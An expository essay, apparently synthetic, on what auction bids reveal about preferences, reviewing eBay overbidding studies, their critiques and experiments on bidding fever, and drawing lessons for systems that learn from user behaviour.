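# When Optimizing for What Users Do Diverges From What Is Good for Them: Evidence From Auction Design

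## What a bid is taken to reveal

Online platforms and many AI systems learn about people from what they do. A shop records purchases, a video site records minutes watched, and engineers adjust the system to increase whatever they recorded. This practice relies on the inference that people want what they choose, which economists call revealed preference. The inference is often right. Auctions are a good place to find out when it is wrong, because a bid is a number that can sometimes be compared with a known price or value.

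*The Bidder's Curse* (Lee and Malmendier, 2007) reproduces a page of eBay search results from 2004 for Cashflow 101, a board game about personal finance. One listing is from a professional retailer offering the game at a fixed price of $129.95. The next is an open auction for the same game, with bidding already at $140.00. The winner would pay at least $10.05 more than the retailer's price, and probably more for postage too, since auction sellers in the paper's data charged $12.51 on average and the retailers charged $9.95 or $10.95.

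A system that learns from purchases could interpret this one in several ways. The simplest is that the game is worth at least $140 to the buyer, who also prefers auctions to shops and would like to see more of them. But the buyer may not have noticed the fixed price on the line above, or may have noticed it and got some extra pleasure from winning. Lee and Malmendier model both of these possibilities, which produce identical purchase records. A buyer who overlooks the fixed price bids what the game is worth to them, so the system gets the value right but draws the wrong advice from it, since it should have pointed to the cheaper listing. A buyer who is caught up in the contest bids more than the game is worth to them, so the system gets both the value and the advice wrong.

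This is an example of a general problem. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) explains that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, which are numerical descriptions of what someone wants. More purchases of the same kind may not rule any of them out.

### Choices and interests

A considered preference is what a person would choose when informed, calm and given time to reflect. For the Cashflow buyer, that was presumably the $129.95 listing. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, make nearly the same distinction, between the tastes that would explain a person's actions and the "normative" preferences that represent the person's actual interests. Welfare means how well things go for the user. The discussion below usually judges it by considered preference, though other standards exist. Engagement is measured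 activity: bids, clicks, time spent, return visits. It is easy to collect, and developers can use it as what *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) calls implicit feedback, for example by tracking how long people listen to a song instead of asking them to rate it. The developers of an auction site could log forty bids from one user in an evening and still not know whether any of them left the user better off.

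The gap between people's choices and their interests can be large. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how new staff joined the retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25 and 43 percent had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave, between 86 and 96 percent were in the plan. If these choices revealed preferences, most employees didn't want the plan under the first system and nearly all wanted it under the second, although what had changed was the default. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that choices may not match interests: passive choice, as in this case, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between the present and the future. A newcomer to online auctions faces at least two of these.

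Behaviour is still useful evidence of what people want, and Beshears and colleagues treat it that way. Asking people what they want has problems of its own. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively by making choices than by writing prompts, and as few as two choices matched the predictive value of a prompt. The participants often misjudged which method served them better. The case for learning from choices is weaker when the system influences those choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that interaction constructs preferences as well as revealing them. Someone who has had four notices that a rival is ahead may want the game more than they did that morning, and their next bid then reflects a desire that the auction helped to produce.

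### From values to bids

How much a bid reveals depends on the rules of the sale. In an ascending or English auction, bidders raise their bids until nobody will go higher, and the highest bidder pays the final bid. In a first-price sealed auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. A second-price sealed auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In a descending or Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. The flower auction at Aalsmeer in the Netherlands sells around 20 million flowers a day this way, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020).

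What a bid reveals also depends on whether the item's value is private or common. An item has a private value when it is worth a different amount to each bidder and nobody's estimate depends on anyone else's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its popular account of the same research, gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. An item has a common value when it is worth the same unknown amount to everybody, as with the right to drill for oil that nobody has yet measured. A rival's bid is then evidence of how much the oil is worth, and a sensible bidder may raise their own estimate after seeing it. Most real sales involve both kinds of value. A board game's value is mostly private, though less so for a buyer who plans to resell it.

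eBay puts a layer of software between the value and the bid. In proxy bidding the user enters a maximum, and the site bids for the user, one step at a time, only as far as it must to stay in front. eBay's *Automatic bidding* help page sets the step at $1.00 while the price is between $25 and $99.99, and at $2.50 from there to $249.99. Suppose an item is worth $100 to Ann, $80 to Ben and $60 to Cal, and each enters exactly that. The software bids them up against one another, Cal drops out, then Ben, and Ann gets the item for $81. What looks on the screen like an ascending auction works almost exactly like a second-price one.

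In 1961, the economist William Vickrey showed in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* that the best strategy under second-price rules is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, as long as values are private and bidders don't collude. Ignoring the small step, Ben's bid decides whether he wins, but if he does, he pays the highest of the other bids. The table gives his gain (his $80 value minus the price) in three situations: Ann stays away and leaves Cal's $60 as the bid to beat, Ann bids a cautious $75, or Ann bids her full $100.

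| Ben's bid | Best rival bid $60 | Best rival bid $75 | Best rival bid $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | +$20 | 0 | 0 |
| $80 (his value) | +$20 | +$5 | 0 |
| $110 | +$20 | +$5 | −$20 |

Bidding $70 never gains Ben anything over bidding $80, and it loses him $5 when Ann is cautious. Bidding $110 changes the result only when Ann bids $100, and then he pays $100 for something worth $80 to him. Ben doesn't have to guess what Ann will do. If his value is *v* and the best rival bid is *r*, the most he can gain is the larger of *v* − *r* and zero, and bidding *v* achieves this for every *r*. Economists call such a strategy dominant.

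Under these rules, a bid should equal the bidder's value, which makes it about as good a measure of value as behavioural data can provide. Under first-price or descending rules, bidders should bid less than their value, since a winner who bids full value gains nothing. Vickrey showed that if values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, and bidders care only about their expected gain, each of *N* bidders bids (*N* − 1)/*N* of their value. With three bidders, Ann would bid about $67, and an observer who mistook her bid for her value would underestimate her value by a third.

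Bids are harder to interpret on the Cashflow page because the buyer can also get the game from a retailer for $129.95. Someone who values the game at $160 should stop bidding at $129.95 and buy from the retailer if the auction goes higher. In Lee and Malmendier's basic model, the best bid is the smaller of the bidder's value and the fixed price. A sensible bid can therefore reflect the retailer's price without revealing how much the bidder values the game.

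Real bidders also depart from the advice to enter their true maximum. eBay tells users that it will notify them when someone outbids them, so that they can decide whether to raise their limit. A bidder with a private value who had entered a true maximum would have no reason to raise it. Yet people in Lee and Malmendier's data bid about twice per auction on average. Some were probably incremental bidders, who raise their bid only after someone outbids them, so most of their recorded bids are well below the most they would pay.

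### What messy bids can still establish

In the standard model of an ascending auction, every bidder holds down a button as the price climbs and releases it when the price reaches their value. In a real saleroom, people call out when they feel like it, jump several steps at once, or keep quiet because others are already bidding. In *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, Haile and Tamer (2003) therefore do without a complete theory of bidding. They assume only that bidders never bid more than they are willing to pay and never let an opponent win at a price they are willing to beat.

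If nobody bids more than the item is worth to them, each person's value is at least their highest bid. If nobody lets a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat, a loser's value is at most the winning bid plus the minimum bid increment, because otherwise the loser would have bid again.

Ann, Ben and Cal are bidding in an auction with a minimum increment of $5. Cal opens at $30, Ben bids $45, Cal bids $50, and Ann wins with a jump to $78. Ben bid as high as $45 but did not bid the $83 needed to beat Ann, so his value lies between $45 and $83. His actual value is $80. By the same reasoning, Cal's value lies between $50 and $83, and it is actually $60. Ann's value is at least $78, but her bids give no upper limit because she won. An observer who treated final bids as values would have put Ben's at $45, just over half its actual level, and wrongly ranked him below Cal.

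A range that wide isn't much use for one person, but Haile and Tamer want to estimate the whole distribution of values, which data from many auctions can narrow down further. If 40 percent of recorded bids are $50 or lower, then at most 40 percent of bidders can have values of $50 or lower, since every value is at or above its bid. Winning prices limit the distribution from the other side. Their simulations and an application to US Forest Service timber auctions show that the resulting bounds can be very tight. If bidders behave as in the button model, the bounds meet at the true distribution. Valid bounds cannot cross, so if the estimated bounds do, something may be wrong with the assumptions, although common values, unrecorded differences between auctions or a small sample can also make them cross. Chesher and Rosen (2017), in *Incomplete English auction models with heterogeneity*, kept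 the two conditions but dropped the requirement that values be private and independent, which lets researchers allow for some of those unrecorded differences.

What the method cannot survive is bidders who break the conditions themselves. Say Ben gets carried away and bids $95 before Ann wins at $100. The calculation now places his value between $95 and $105. That is a much narrower range than before, and it is wrong, because the item is still worth $80 to him. An overbid above one's own value breaks the condition that nobody bids more than they are willing to pay, at least if willingness means what Ben would stand by the next day. (An overbid above the posted price, like the one on the Cashflow page, is a different thing. A buyer who values the game at $160 and pays $140 has paid too much without exceeding their value.)

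Sniping, which means bidding in the last seconds so that rivals cannot respond, breaks the condition that nobody lets an opponent win at a beatable price. Suppose Ben is an incremental bidder and leads at $45. Ann bids $50 two seconds before a fixed closing time, and the auction ends. The calculated ceiling on Ben's value is $55, though he would have bid up to $80 given another minute. In a footnote, Haile and Tamer name internet auctions with fixed closing times as an exception. The bidders in their timber sales were all physically present throughout. Overbidding makes Ben's value look too high and sniping makes it look too low, so an analyst cannot fix both with one correction and has to know something about how each bid was made.

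Systems that learn from clicks rest on similar assumptions, which their builders don't always write down. One is that a user who clicked on something wanted it at least as much as whatever they gave up for it, which can be false if they clicked in a moment of excitement. Another is that a user who scrolled past something didn't want it, which can be false if they were in a hurry. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes current practice as relying heavily on what users' choices or clicks suggest they want, and reports an emerging consensus that this is not enough, since such preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (fitted to whatever the person has come to expect). Auctions are a useful test case for these worries because the rules are explicit, the theory predicts a particular number, and economists have spent decades studying how people deviate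 from it.

Bids are also easier to study than most of what a recommender or a chatbot records, because bidders pay money and a researcher can put a price on a mistake. In Lee and Malmendier's Cashflow data, 42 percent of auctions ended above the fixed price. Schneider (2016), in a comment on *The Bidder's Curse*, disputes that this shows anything but standard behaviour, but the difference between the two prices can still be measured in dollars. An evening of videos takes the viewer's time, which has no posted price, so a researcher has to ask whether the viewer regrets it or run an experiment.

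## Testing whether people pay too much

A board game's shop price is easier to observe than its value to a stranger. Lee and Malmendier (*American Economic Review*, 2011) therefore tested for overbidding without estimating anyone's value. They checked whether an auction ended above a posted price at which the same bidders could have bought the same item at any time. They count a bid above that price as an overbid, whether or not it exceeds the bidder's value.

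### Why a sensible bid stops at the posted price

Suppose Dana values Cashflow 101 at $160 and can buy it from a retailer for $129.95. She is thinking of bidding $145 in an auction. Bidding $145 instead of $129.95 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid falls between the two. If that bid is $140, Dana wins and pays $140, which is $10.05 more than she would have paid the retailer. If she bids only $100 and the highest rival bid is $110, she misses the chance to get the game for $110. Her best bid is therefore $129.95. If everyone stops at their value or the posted price, whichever is lower, no auction ends above the posted price, however much people want the game and whatever they believe about one another.

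This changes if the retailer might sell out. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the posted price will still be available after the auction. Losing is then worth $24.04 to Dana (0.8 × $30.05), so she should bid up to $135.96, the price at which winning is worth the same amount. In general, if a bidder's value *v* is above the posted price *p*, and that price has probability *α* of still being available after the auction, the bidder should bid up to *v* − *α*(*v* − *p*). An auction can therefore end above the posted price even when every bidder is acting sensibly.

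But Dana could also have bought the game before the auction, for a certain gain of $30.05. Entering the auction makes sense only if

P(win) × (*v* − average price when she wins) + P(lose) × *α*(*v* − *p*) ≥ *v* − *p*.

If she has an even chance of winning, the average price she pays when she wins has to be $123.94 or less, about $6 below the retailer's. She needs that discount to make up for the times she loses the auction and then finds the retailer sold out. The trouble of going back to the retailer's page, a switching cost, has the same effect because it also makes losing worse. Buyers who value the game at less than the posted price won't knowingly pay more than it is worth to them. Lee and Malmendier prove that with uncertainty, switching costs or both, the expected auction price is still below the posted price.

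A single auction that ends above the posted price therefore contradicts only the simplest model. If auctions end above the posted price on average, that also contradicts the less strict models. Both conclusions assume that Dana knows about the retailer.

### What buyers paid

The main data are 167 eBay auctions of Cashflow 101 between February and September 2004. Two retailers offered the game throughout that period, at $129.95 until the end of July and $139.95 after that. Of all the auctions, 42 percent ended above the retailers' price, 27 percent ended more than $10 above it, and 16 percent ended more than $20 above it. The postage charge was known for 139 auctions, and with postage included, 73 percent of these cost the winner more than the retailer would have.

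The averages are less dramatic. Before postage, the mean auction price was $0.28 above the posted price, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $2.27 below to $2.84 above. The theory requires only that the average auction price be lower than the posted price, which this interval allows. With postage, the mean was $2.69 above, with an interval from $0.19 to $5.20 above. Buyers have to pay postage, so the second figure is the better measure of what they lost, but some of the loss may come from ignoring postage and have little to do with the retailer. Einav, Kuchler and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Sale Strategies in Online Markets Using Matched Listings*, estimated from eBay's 2009 records that an extra dollar of postage lowered the auction price by only about 82 cents.

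The auctions apparently offered nothing better than the retailers did. The retailers sold only new games, included all the bonus items and accepted returns for six months, while some of the auctioned games were used or incomplete. The retailers also had far better reputations. Lee and Malmendier showed 99 students three descriptions without prices or sellers' names, two from auctions and one from a retailer. Of the 96 who answered, half chose the retailer's game, 35 percent were indifferent and 15 percent preferred one of the auctioned games. Fake bids by sellers are also unlikely to explain the overbidding, since overbid auctions typically received several bids above the posted price, and a seller who kept placing fake bids would risk losing the sale.

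To see whether Cashflow was a special case, they collected another 1,886 auctions in 2007, in twelve categories from electronics to perfume, and compared each with the cheapest fixed price for the same product at about the time the auction closed. This time 48 percent ended above the fixed price. The average auction price was 9.98 percent higher than the fixed price, or 4.46 percent higher with postage included. They could not be sure that these fixed prices would stay available, so their argument here depends on the average price.

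### Two overbidders are enough

Only 17 percent of the 807 Cashflow bidders ever bid above the posted price, even though 42 percent of the eBay auctions ended above it. The winner pays roughly the second-highest bid, so two overbidders are enough to push the final price above the posted one, however carefully everyone else bids.

Let *q* be the chance that any one bidder overbids, and let *n* people bid independently. The chance that nobody overbids is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the chance that exactly one person does is *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the price exceeds the posted price is what remains:

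1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ − *nq*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹

| Bidders in the auction | 5% overbid | 10% overbid | 17% overbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 8 | 6% | 19% | 41% |
| 16 | 19% | 49% | 78% |

The Cashflow auctions had 8.4 bidders on average, and the formula gives about 41 percent for eight bidders when *q* is 0.17. This is close to the actual 42 percent partly by luck, because the 17 percent counts people who overbid at least once in any auction, rather than the chance of overbidding in a particular one, and the real auctions had between one and eighteen bidders. The formula still illustrates why adding careful bidders to an auction does nothing to protect the careless ones. An average over all bidders would look reasonable, while the sales records would mostly reflect the people with the highest bids.

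Lee and Malmendier call this the bidder's curse. Unlike the better-known winner's curse, which occurs only when bidders misjudge an item's common value, it can occur even when all bidders know exactly what the item is worth to them.

### Did they overlook the cheaper listing?

If bidders overpay because they don't notice the retailer's listing, they should overpay more often when that listing is further from the auction on the screen. The distance shouldn't matter to a buyer who has compared the prices. For each bid, Lee and Malmendier reconstructed eBay's list of Cashflow auctions and retail listings at that moment, in the default order. Each extra row between an auction and the nearest retail listing raised the odds that the auction received the bid by 11 to 18 percent, depending on the controls. For auctions no more than $5 above the posted price, each row roughly doubled the odds. With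 a band of $10, the increase was 37 percent and only marginally significant.

The effect was clearest for a person's first bid in an auction. The paper interprets this as a sign that people check the retailer's price at first, then forget it once they are responding to messages that they have been outbid. eBay's message had a link for raising the bid but none to the page of other listings. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for later bids was still an increase of nearly 80 percent per row, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

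The other leading explanation is that people enjoy winning or get caught up in the contest. To compare this with inattention, the researchers simulated auctions with eight bidders and a posted price of $130. With the observed share of overbidders, either explanation could reproduce the observed share of overpriced auctions. But when winning was worth at most $10 to a bidder, the simulation could not produce auctions that ended $30 above the posted price, as 6 percent of the real ones did. This is evidence against a mild pleasure in winning, but little evidence against a strong one, because the researchers chose the $10 limit themselves. They accept that other causes may contribute alongside inattention.

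### The case against

Buyers may have missed the retailer's listing because eBay never showed it to them. eBay's default search generally returned a listing only if its title contained every word in the query. Podwol and Schneider (2011) report in *Testing for Nonstandard Behavior in Auctions in the Presence of Unobserved Demand* that on one day in 2010, a search for "Batman Begins DVD" returned 699 listings, "Batman Begins 2005 DVD" returned 265, and "Batman Begins on DVD" returned 5. A buyer would have to try several searches, and repeat them as listings came and went, to be confident of finding the best price.

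Both Cashflow retailers wrote "cashflow" as one word and left out the word "game". Someone who searched for "cash flow 101" or "cashflow game" might have found several auctions and neither retailer. Lee and Malmendier had argued instead that the retailers' detailed titles made their listings more likely than most auctions to appear in searches with more words. Nobody has settled this for Cashflow, since the published data don't include the auction titles.

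The 2007 data do include titles, and when Podwol and Schneider read them, they found 99 auctions matched with the wrong product. One was for an electric shaver that sold for $79.50 but was matched with a $17.75 replacement part. These errors accounted for nearly all of the most extreme overbidding. Removing them cut the average overpayment, with postage, from 4.7 percent (slightly above the working paper's figure) to 0.7 percent. One self-help book, *The Secret*, made up 12 percent of the sample and sold for an average of 35 percent more than its fixed price. Without it, auctions ended an average of 3.8 percent below the fixed price. The case for ruling out uncertainty and switching costs as explanations rests on the average overpayment, which depended heavily on this one book. Still, dropping the worst product after seeing the results would be a poor way to estimate how common overbidding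 is.

They also tested the search explanation directly. When the auction's title contained the word "new" and the fixed-price title didn't, so that a search for "new" would find only the auction, 60 percent of auctions ended above the fixed price. When both titles or neither contained the word, 38 percent did, and the average auction price was 1.2 percent below the fixed price. This supports the idea that search problems cause some overbidding, though 38 percent is still a lot. Alternatively, the word "new" in the auction's title may have reassured people.

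In fresh data on 551 auctions of new DVDs from autumn 2008, Podwol and Schneider found that 23 percent ended above the cheapest fixed price, while the average auction price was 18 percent below it. Among auctions for the Disney film *Camp Rock*, 27 percent were overbid, but that fell to 12 percent where the titles of the auction and fixed-price listings didn't differ in any of the words they examined, and only 4 percent went over by more than a dollar. Einav and colleagues studied 244,119 sets of listings in which one seller offered the same item repeatedly, and found that by 2009 auction prices generally stayed below the seller's own posted price. They describe auctions that exceeded it as more common a decade earlier, so the 2004 figures may reflect a habit that had faded, or at least a market that had changed.

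Schneider's comment, published in 2016, concludes that the overbidding is "not inconsistent with standard behavior" given likely search costs. Careful shoppers could therefore have produced these data, but the comment doesn't show that they did. *Search Costs and Equilibrium Price Dispersion in Auction Markets* (Backus, Podwol and Schneider, 2014) provides separate evidence that search was costly on eBay, identifying the costs from an abrupt change in how visible eBay's search tool made an auction. The proof about average prices assumes that the buyer already knows the posted price, so it doesn't rule out search costs as an explanation the way it rules out switching costs.

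### An experiment, and a reply

In a laboratory, researchers can control how much money bidders give up to check a price. Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss (2017), in *Opportunity cost, inattention and the bidder's curse*, had 64 students bid in pairs for a fictitious item that the loser could then buy at a fixed price. Before each auction, a student could either see that price or spend 30 seconds moving sliders on a screen for pay that varied. When the slider task paid nothing, students looked up the price 93 percent of the time. At the highest rate of pay, they looked it up 10 percent of the time, and the share of bids above the fixed price rose from 37 to 59 percent.

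Students who overbid without looking up the price were mostly better off for it, even though their bids were mistakes when judged against the posted price. Those who won earned 27 units of experimental money on average, including their earnings from the sliders. They would have earned about 4 if they had looked up the price and bid exactly that.

Yet a third of the bids by students who had looked at the fixed price were also above it, and search costs can't explain those. About a fifth of informed bids were too high by more than 5 units, worth 50 Canadian cents. Other experiments make this overbidding puzzling. Freeman and colleagues report that in an earlier one, where the fixed price was free to see and the item was available until the auction began, only 4 of 359 bids exceeded the fixed price.

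In a reply published alongside the comment, Malmendier argues that Schneider's analysis and data confirm and complement the original findings, but concedes that neither side can measure from its data how much of the overbidding comes from ordinary search costs and how much from bias. That concession is right on the evidence above, because both sides can see that a buyer paid $140 while a $129.95 listing existed, but not what was on that buyer's screen. The two causes also call for different responses. Better search results would help a buyer who never found the retailer, but might do nothing for one who scrolled past it.

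It seems fair to conclude that many eBay auctions ended above an available price, partly because buyers didn't find the lower one. The claim that buyers overpay *on average* is much weaker than it looked in 2011. It is still unknown how often buyers ignored a lower price they could see.

### Gift cards and round numbers

Gift cards avoid the search problem because the listing states the card's face value, so anyone who pays more than that is clearly overpaying. In *Bidding Fever in eBay Auctions of Amazon.com Gift Certificates* (2011), Matthew Jones found that 41 percent of the auctions ended above face value, which he attributed to excitement.

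Podwol and Schneider point out that the buyers were unusual. Most of the winners bought almost nothing but gift cards, often dozens a month, and regularly paid over face value. In 85 percent of purchases, the price was less than $1 above face value, which a small benefit could cover. Someone who pays $50.80 for a $50 card and gets 2 percent back from a credit card company has spent $49.78. Other buyers may have had eBay coupons, wanted to build up a feedback score cheaply, or had money in PayPal, which Amazon did not accept. Some may have been laundering money. These suggestions come from internet forums, and nobody has shown how many buyers they describe, but they show that two ways of buying the same $50 of credit may not be equivalent to the buyer.

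Van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent (2025), in *Round Bidding in Auctions*, looked for mistakes without using a posted price. They collected data on 678,449 auctions from VakantieVeilingen, a Dutch-language site that sells event tickets, beauty treatments and consumer goods. Bids are in whole euros, and 31 percent were multiples of five, although only one in five whole numbers is. Because the site sells the same items repeatedly, they could compare winning bids for identical items. Winning bids at multiples of five were on average at least a euro higher than other winning bids, and the median winning bid was €19.

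Whether round winning bids are higher or lower than others helps show why people bid round numbers. If people choose a round number as a budget, to stop themselves spending too much, round winning bids should be lower. If they round because working out the best bid is tiresome, some will round up and some down, and those who round up will be more likely to win, so round winning bids should be higher. Experience also seems to help. Among people who took part in at least ten auctions, later bids were less often round and later winning bids were lower.

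To estimate how many bidders favor round numbers, van Oldeniel and colleagues concentrate on the last five seconds, when 81 percent of the auctions are won and nobody has time to respond. The winner pays their own bid, so a sensible bidder weighs a better chance of winning against a higher price. In the model, some bidders can't choose the best whole number and must take the nearest multiple of five. Someone whose best bid is €18 for an item worth €24 to them would bid €20, and gain €4 instead of €6 if they won. The researchers fit the model separately to each of the 100 most frequently auctioned items. The median estimate is that 21 percent of bidders have this bias, which costs them nearly 10 percent of their expected surplus, the difference between value and price. That is a much smaller loss than 10 percent of the price. These estimates depend on how the model describes everyone else's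 bidding, but the finding that round winning bids are higher does not, and no problem with eBay's search tool can explain that finding.

### Before calling a purchase a mistake

Before calling a purchase a mistake, an analyst needs an identical item to compare it with. Podwol and Schneider plotted every *Casino Royale* DVD auction on eBay in October 2008. One auction ended $16 higher than another, but it was for a collector's edition. Another pair ended $3 apart, but they were for different films, one from 2006 and the other from 1967. Differences in postage, condition, the seller's reputation and the means of payment can also make two listings unsuitable for comparison.

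The cheaper alternative must also have been visible to that buyer at the time, not just listed somewhere on the site. A platform can partly check this by logging which results it displayed next to the one the user chose. But the platform can't tell from the log whether the user read them, or whether reading them would have been worth the trouble.

Finally, the matches have to be correct, and a large sample doesn't guarantee that. An analyst looking for overpayment will usually compare each sale with the cheapest match available, which is the one most likely to be a spare part rather than the item itself. Choosing the lowest price selects for matching errors, much as an auction selects for overbidders, so somebody has to read the listing titles to check the matches.

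## Bidding fever and whether the thrill counts as a benefit

Some students in Freeman and colleagues' experiment bid above a fixed price they had already looked up, which search costs can't explain. One old explanation is bidding fever, in which the contest itself makes people willing to bid more. Roman jurists called it *calor licitantis*, the bidder's heat. One of them, Paulus, held that if it had inflated the price of a tax lease, the winner should get the lease only by providing reliable guarantors.

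Even if bidding fever happens, it may not harm bidders, because they may enjoy the contest and be willing to pay for it.

### What could raise the bids

Researchers have used "fever" to mean several things. Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, proposed that rivalry, time pressure and an audience cause physical arousal in bidders, which interferes with careful thought. If so, people should bid more when the auction moves quickly and when they feel they are competing directly with someone.

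Bidding fever may also come from attachment. Someone who has led an auction for two days may begin to feel that the item is already theirs and raise their bid to avoid losing it. Heyman, Orhun and Ariely (2004), in *Auction fever*, call this quasi-endowment. The effect should grow the longer a bidder leads, and it doesn't depend on time pressure.

Escalation comes from effort already spent. A bidder who has followed an auction all evening may keep going so that the evening wasn't wasted, even if they have never been in the lead. (Sites that charge for each bid add money to the effort.)

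Bidders may also follow one another, taking a long list of bids as a sign that the item or the seller is good. This mainly affects which auctions newcomers join. Following other bidders can be sensible when the item has a common value, but not when the bids piled up only because the auction started at a low price. Simonsohn and Ariely (2008) found that eBay DVD auctions starting at $1 had collected 8.8 bids on average by the time they reached $10, while those starting at $9 had collected 2.7.

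The difference between arousal and attachment matters for protecting bidders. Slowing the clock might calm an aroused bidder, but it would give a bidder attached to the item more time in the lead.

### What happens in the laboratory

The best-known stories are extreme. *Auctions and Auction Fever* (Ku, 2000) describes a class of executive MBA students who bid for a $20 bill under the rule that the two highest bidders both had to pay. The winner bid $2,000 and the runner-up lost $1,950. The winner later admitted to going "well over my self-imposed limits". In 1999, charities in Chicago auctioned fiberglass cows that had stood on the city's streets. The 65 cows in the live auction were estimated at an average of $4,081 and sold for an average of $32,300.

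Both cases have possible explanations other than bidding fever. In the classroom, the runner-up also had to pay, which gives a losing bidder a reason to continue, at least while the bid increments are small. The cow buyers were giving to charity, and the estimates may have been bad. Ku also reports an analysis of the cow auctions by Malhotra and Murnighan, who found that bidders were more likely to exceed their own limits near the end, when only a few rivals remained. That fits arousal better than escalation, though they also found some support for escalation.

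Controlled experiments can separate the causes of higher bids, though the studies so far differ on what those causes are. Heyman and colleagues ran one auction with hypothetical bids and one with real money, and found that people bid more when they faced more rival bids and when they had been the high bidder for longer. Ku and colleagues combined sales records and surveys with a laboratory experiment that varied sunk costs and the number of rivals, and found signs of both arousal and escalation. *Auction Fever: Theory and Experimental Evidence* attributes the higher bids in dynamic auctions largely to attachment, based on an experiment in which bidders knew only roughly what a hypothetical item was worth to them.

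The marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Peter Popkowski Leszczyc studied how the speed of a rival's response affects bidding. They told participants they were bidding in a live campus auction, but the rival was a program whose speed the researchers controlled. People were willing to pay more when the rival outbid them quickly. Time pressure alone did not have this effect, and neither did a fast response when participants thought that software, rather than another person, had set its speed.

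Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015), in *Auction Fever!*, tested speed and rivalry together while measuring heart rates. They had 240 students bid in groups of three in auctions where the price rose by one unit (€0.20) at a time until only one bidder was left. The price went up every half second for some students and every five seconds for others. Some faced other students, and some faced computers that replayed bids from the human auctions. The item's resale value was the same for everyone but unknown until the end, with an average of 70.5 units. These were the average final prices:

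| | Human rivals | Computer rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Fast clock | 70.53 | 68.68 |
| Slow clock | 68.51 | 68.14 |

The fast clock raised the price by about 2 units, or 3 percent, when students bid against people, but by only about half a unit when they bid against computers. The students' own bids didn't rise significantly against computers. This is also evidence against the idea that students stayed in too long because they couldn't click fast enough, since that would have happened against computers too.

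The effect is smaller than the name "bidding fever" suggests. In the fast auctions against people, the average price was almost exactly the item's average value, so the students bid away their expected profit but did not take on expected losses. Heart rates rose with the faster clock against both kinds of rival, but higher heart rates were associated with higher bids only against people. Even there, the rise in heart rate accounted for only about 16 percent of the clock's effect on bids.

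In a second experiment, with 216 students and only human rivals, bidders had to click to stay in. They had at least 25 seconds to decide in the slow version and five in the fast one. The faster clock raised the average price from 130.3 to 131.6 units, and giving bidders nicknames and avatars raised it from 130.6 to 131.4. The item was worth 132.5 on average, so the typical price was again no higher than the expected value. Self-reported arousal accounted for most of the clock's effect this time. But the arousal scale included a question about whether it was fun to bid against the others, so it may partly have measured enjoyment.

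Adam and colleagues' results on time pressure may conflict less with Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc's than they first appear to. In an auction with a rising clock, a faster clock puts bidders under more time pressure and also makes each rival's decision to stay in arrive sooner.

### What happens on eBay

Fever is harder to find in ordinary online auctions. In the summer of 2007, Podwol and Schneider sold 420 new DVDs on eBay, listing them in pairs with the same film, wording, seller, postage and closing time. Bidding started at $0.99 for one copy in each pair and at about $6.85 on average for the other.

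A low starting price gives bidding fever time to develop. By the time the auctions with the lower starting price reached the other copy's starting price, they had attracted an average of 4.8 bidders and 7.6 bids. People had also spent more time in these auctions and more time in the lead. If arousal, attachment, escalation or the tendency to follow other bidders grows with this activity, a lower starting price should lead to more bids from that point on and a higher final price.

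In the 114 auctions from pairs where both copies passed the higher starting price, the copy that started at $0.99 ended 49 cents lower on average, whereas bidding fever would have pushed its price higher. One film accounted for much of that difference, but without it the $0.99 copy still ended 29 cents lower.

Earlier eBay studies had disagreed, and Simonsohn and Ariely had found that an auction's starting price strongly affected whether it received another bid. Podwol and Schneider reproduced that effect in their own records of 1,920 auctions, but they think it came from an unfair comparison. If two auctions both stand at $7, one that started at $0.99 must have had at least two bidders, while one that started at $7 may have had only one. The first is more likely to get another bid because a second interested person has already turned up. When they left out auctions with one bidder and compared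 copies of the same film, in the same condition, ending on the same day, the effect disappeared. The published version, *Nonstandard bidder behavior in real-world auctions* (Podwol and Schneider, 2016), concludes that there is little evidence that these behaviours matter in the field.

I find this convincing as evidence about slow auctions, but it doesn't rule out competitive arousal.

Podwol and Schneider note that their comparison does not test a version of arousal that needs only one determined rival, because both copies had at least two bidders. Their auctions also lasted three days, and only 12 percent of the bids came in the last ten minutes. Few of their bidders can therefore have faced the quick responses that raised bids in the laboratory.

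The low price of a DVD is a weaker explanation. McCarter and Winn (2019), in *The Rational Irrationality of Auction Fever*, studied gift cards, consumer products on eBay and a laboratory auction, and found in all three that people were less likely to catch the fever as the stakes rose. The title comes from a theory in political economy that people indulge in irrational behaviour more when it harms them less. On that theory, fever should have been easier to find in auctions of cheap DVDs.

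*Auction Fever* (Adam, Ku and Lux, 2019) offers more mixed evidence on how stakes affect bidding. Students did a matching task, either against the clock with energizing music and prizes for the best scores, or at an easy pace with spa music, and then made sealed bids for jars of coins. The stressful task raised bids, and its effect did not differ significantly between a jar worth €2.37 and one worth €11.85. After the stressful task, the winning price was €0.46 higher for the small jar and €0.96 higher for the large one, though this difference in prices was only marginally significant. As a share of the jar's value, the increase fell from 19 to 8 percent. Higher stakes may therefore make the overbid larger in money but smaller relative to the item's value.

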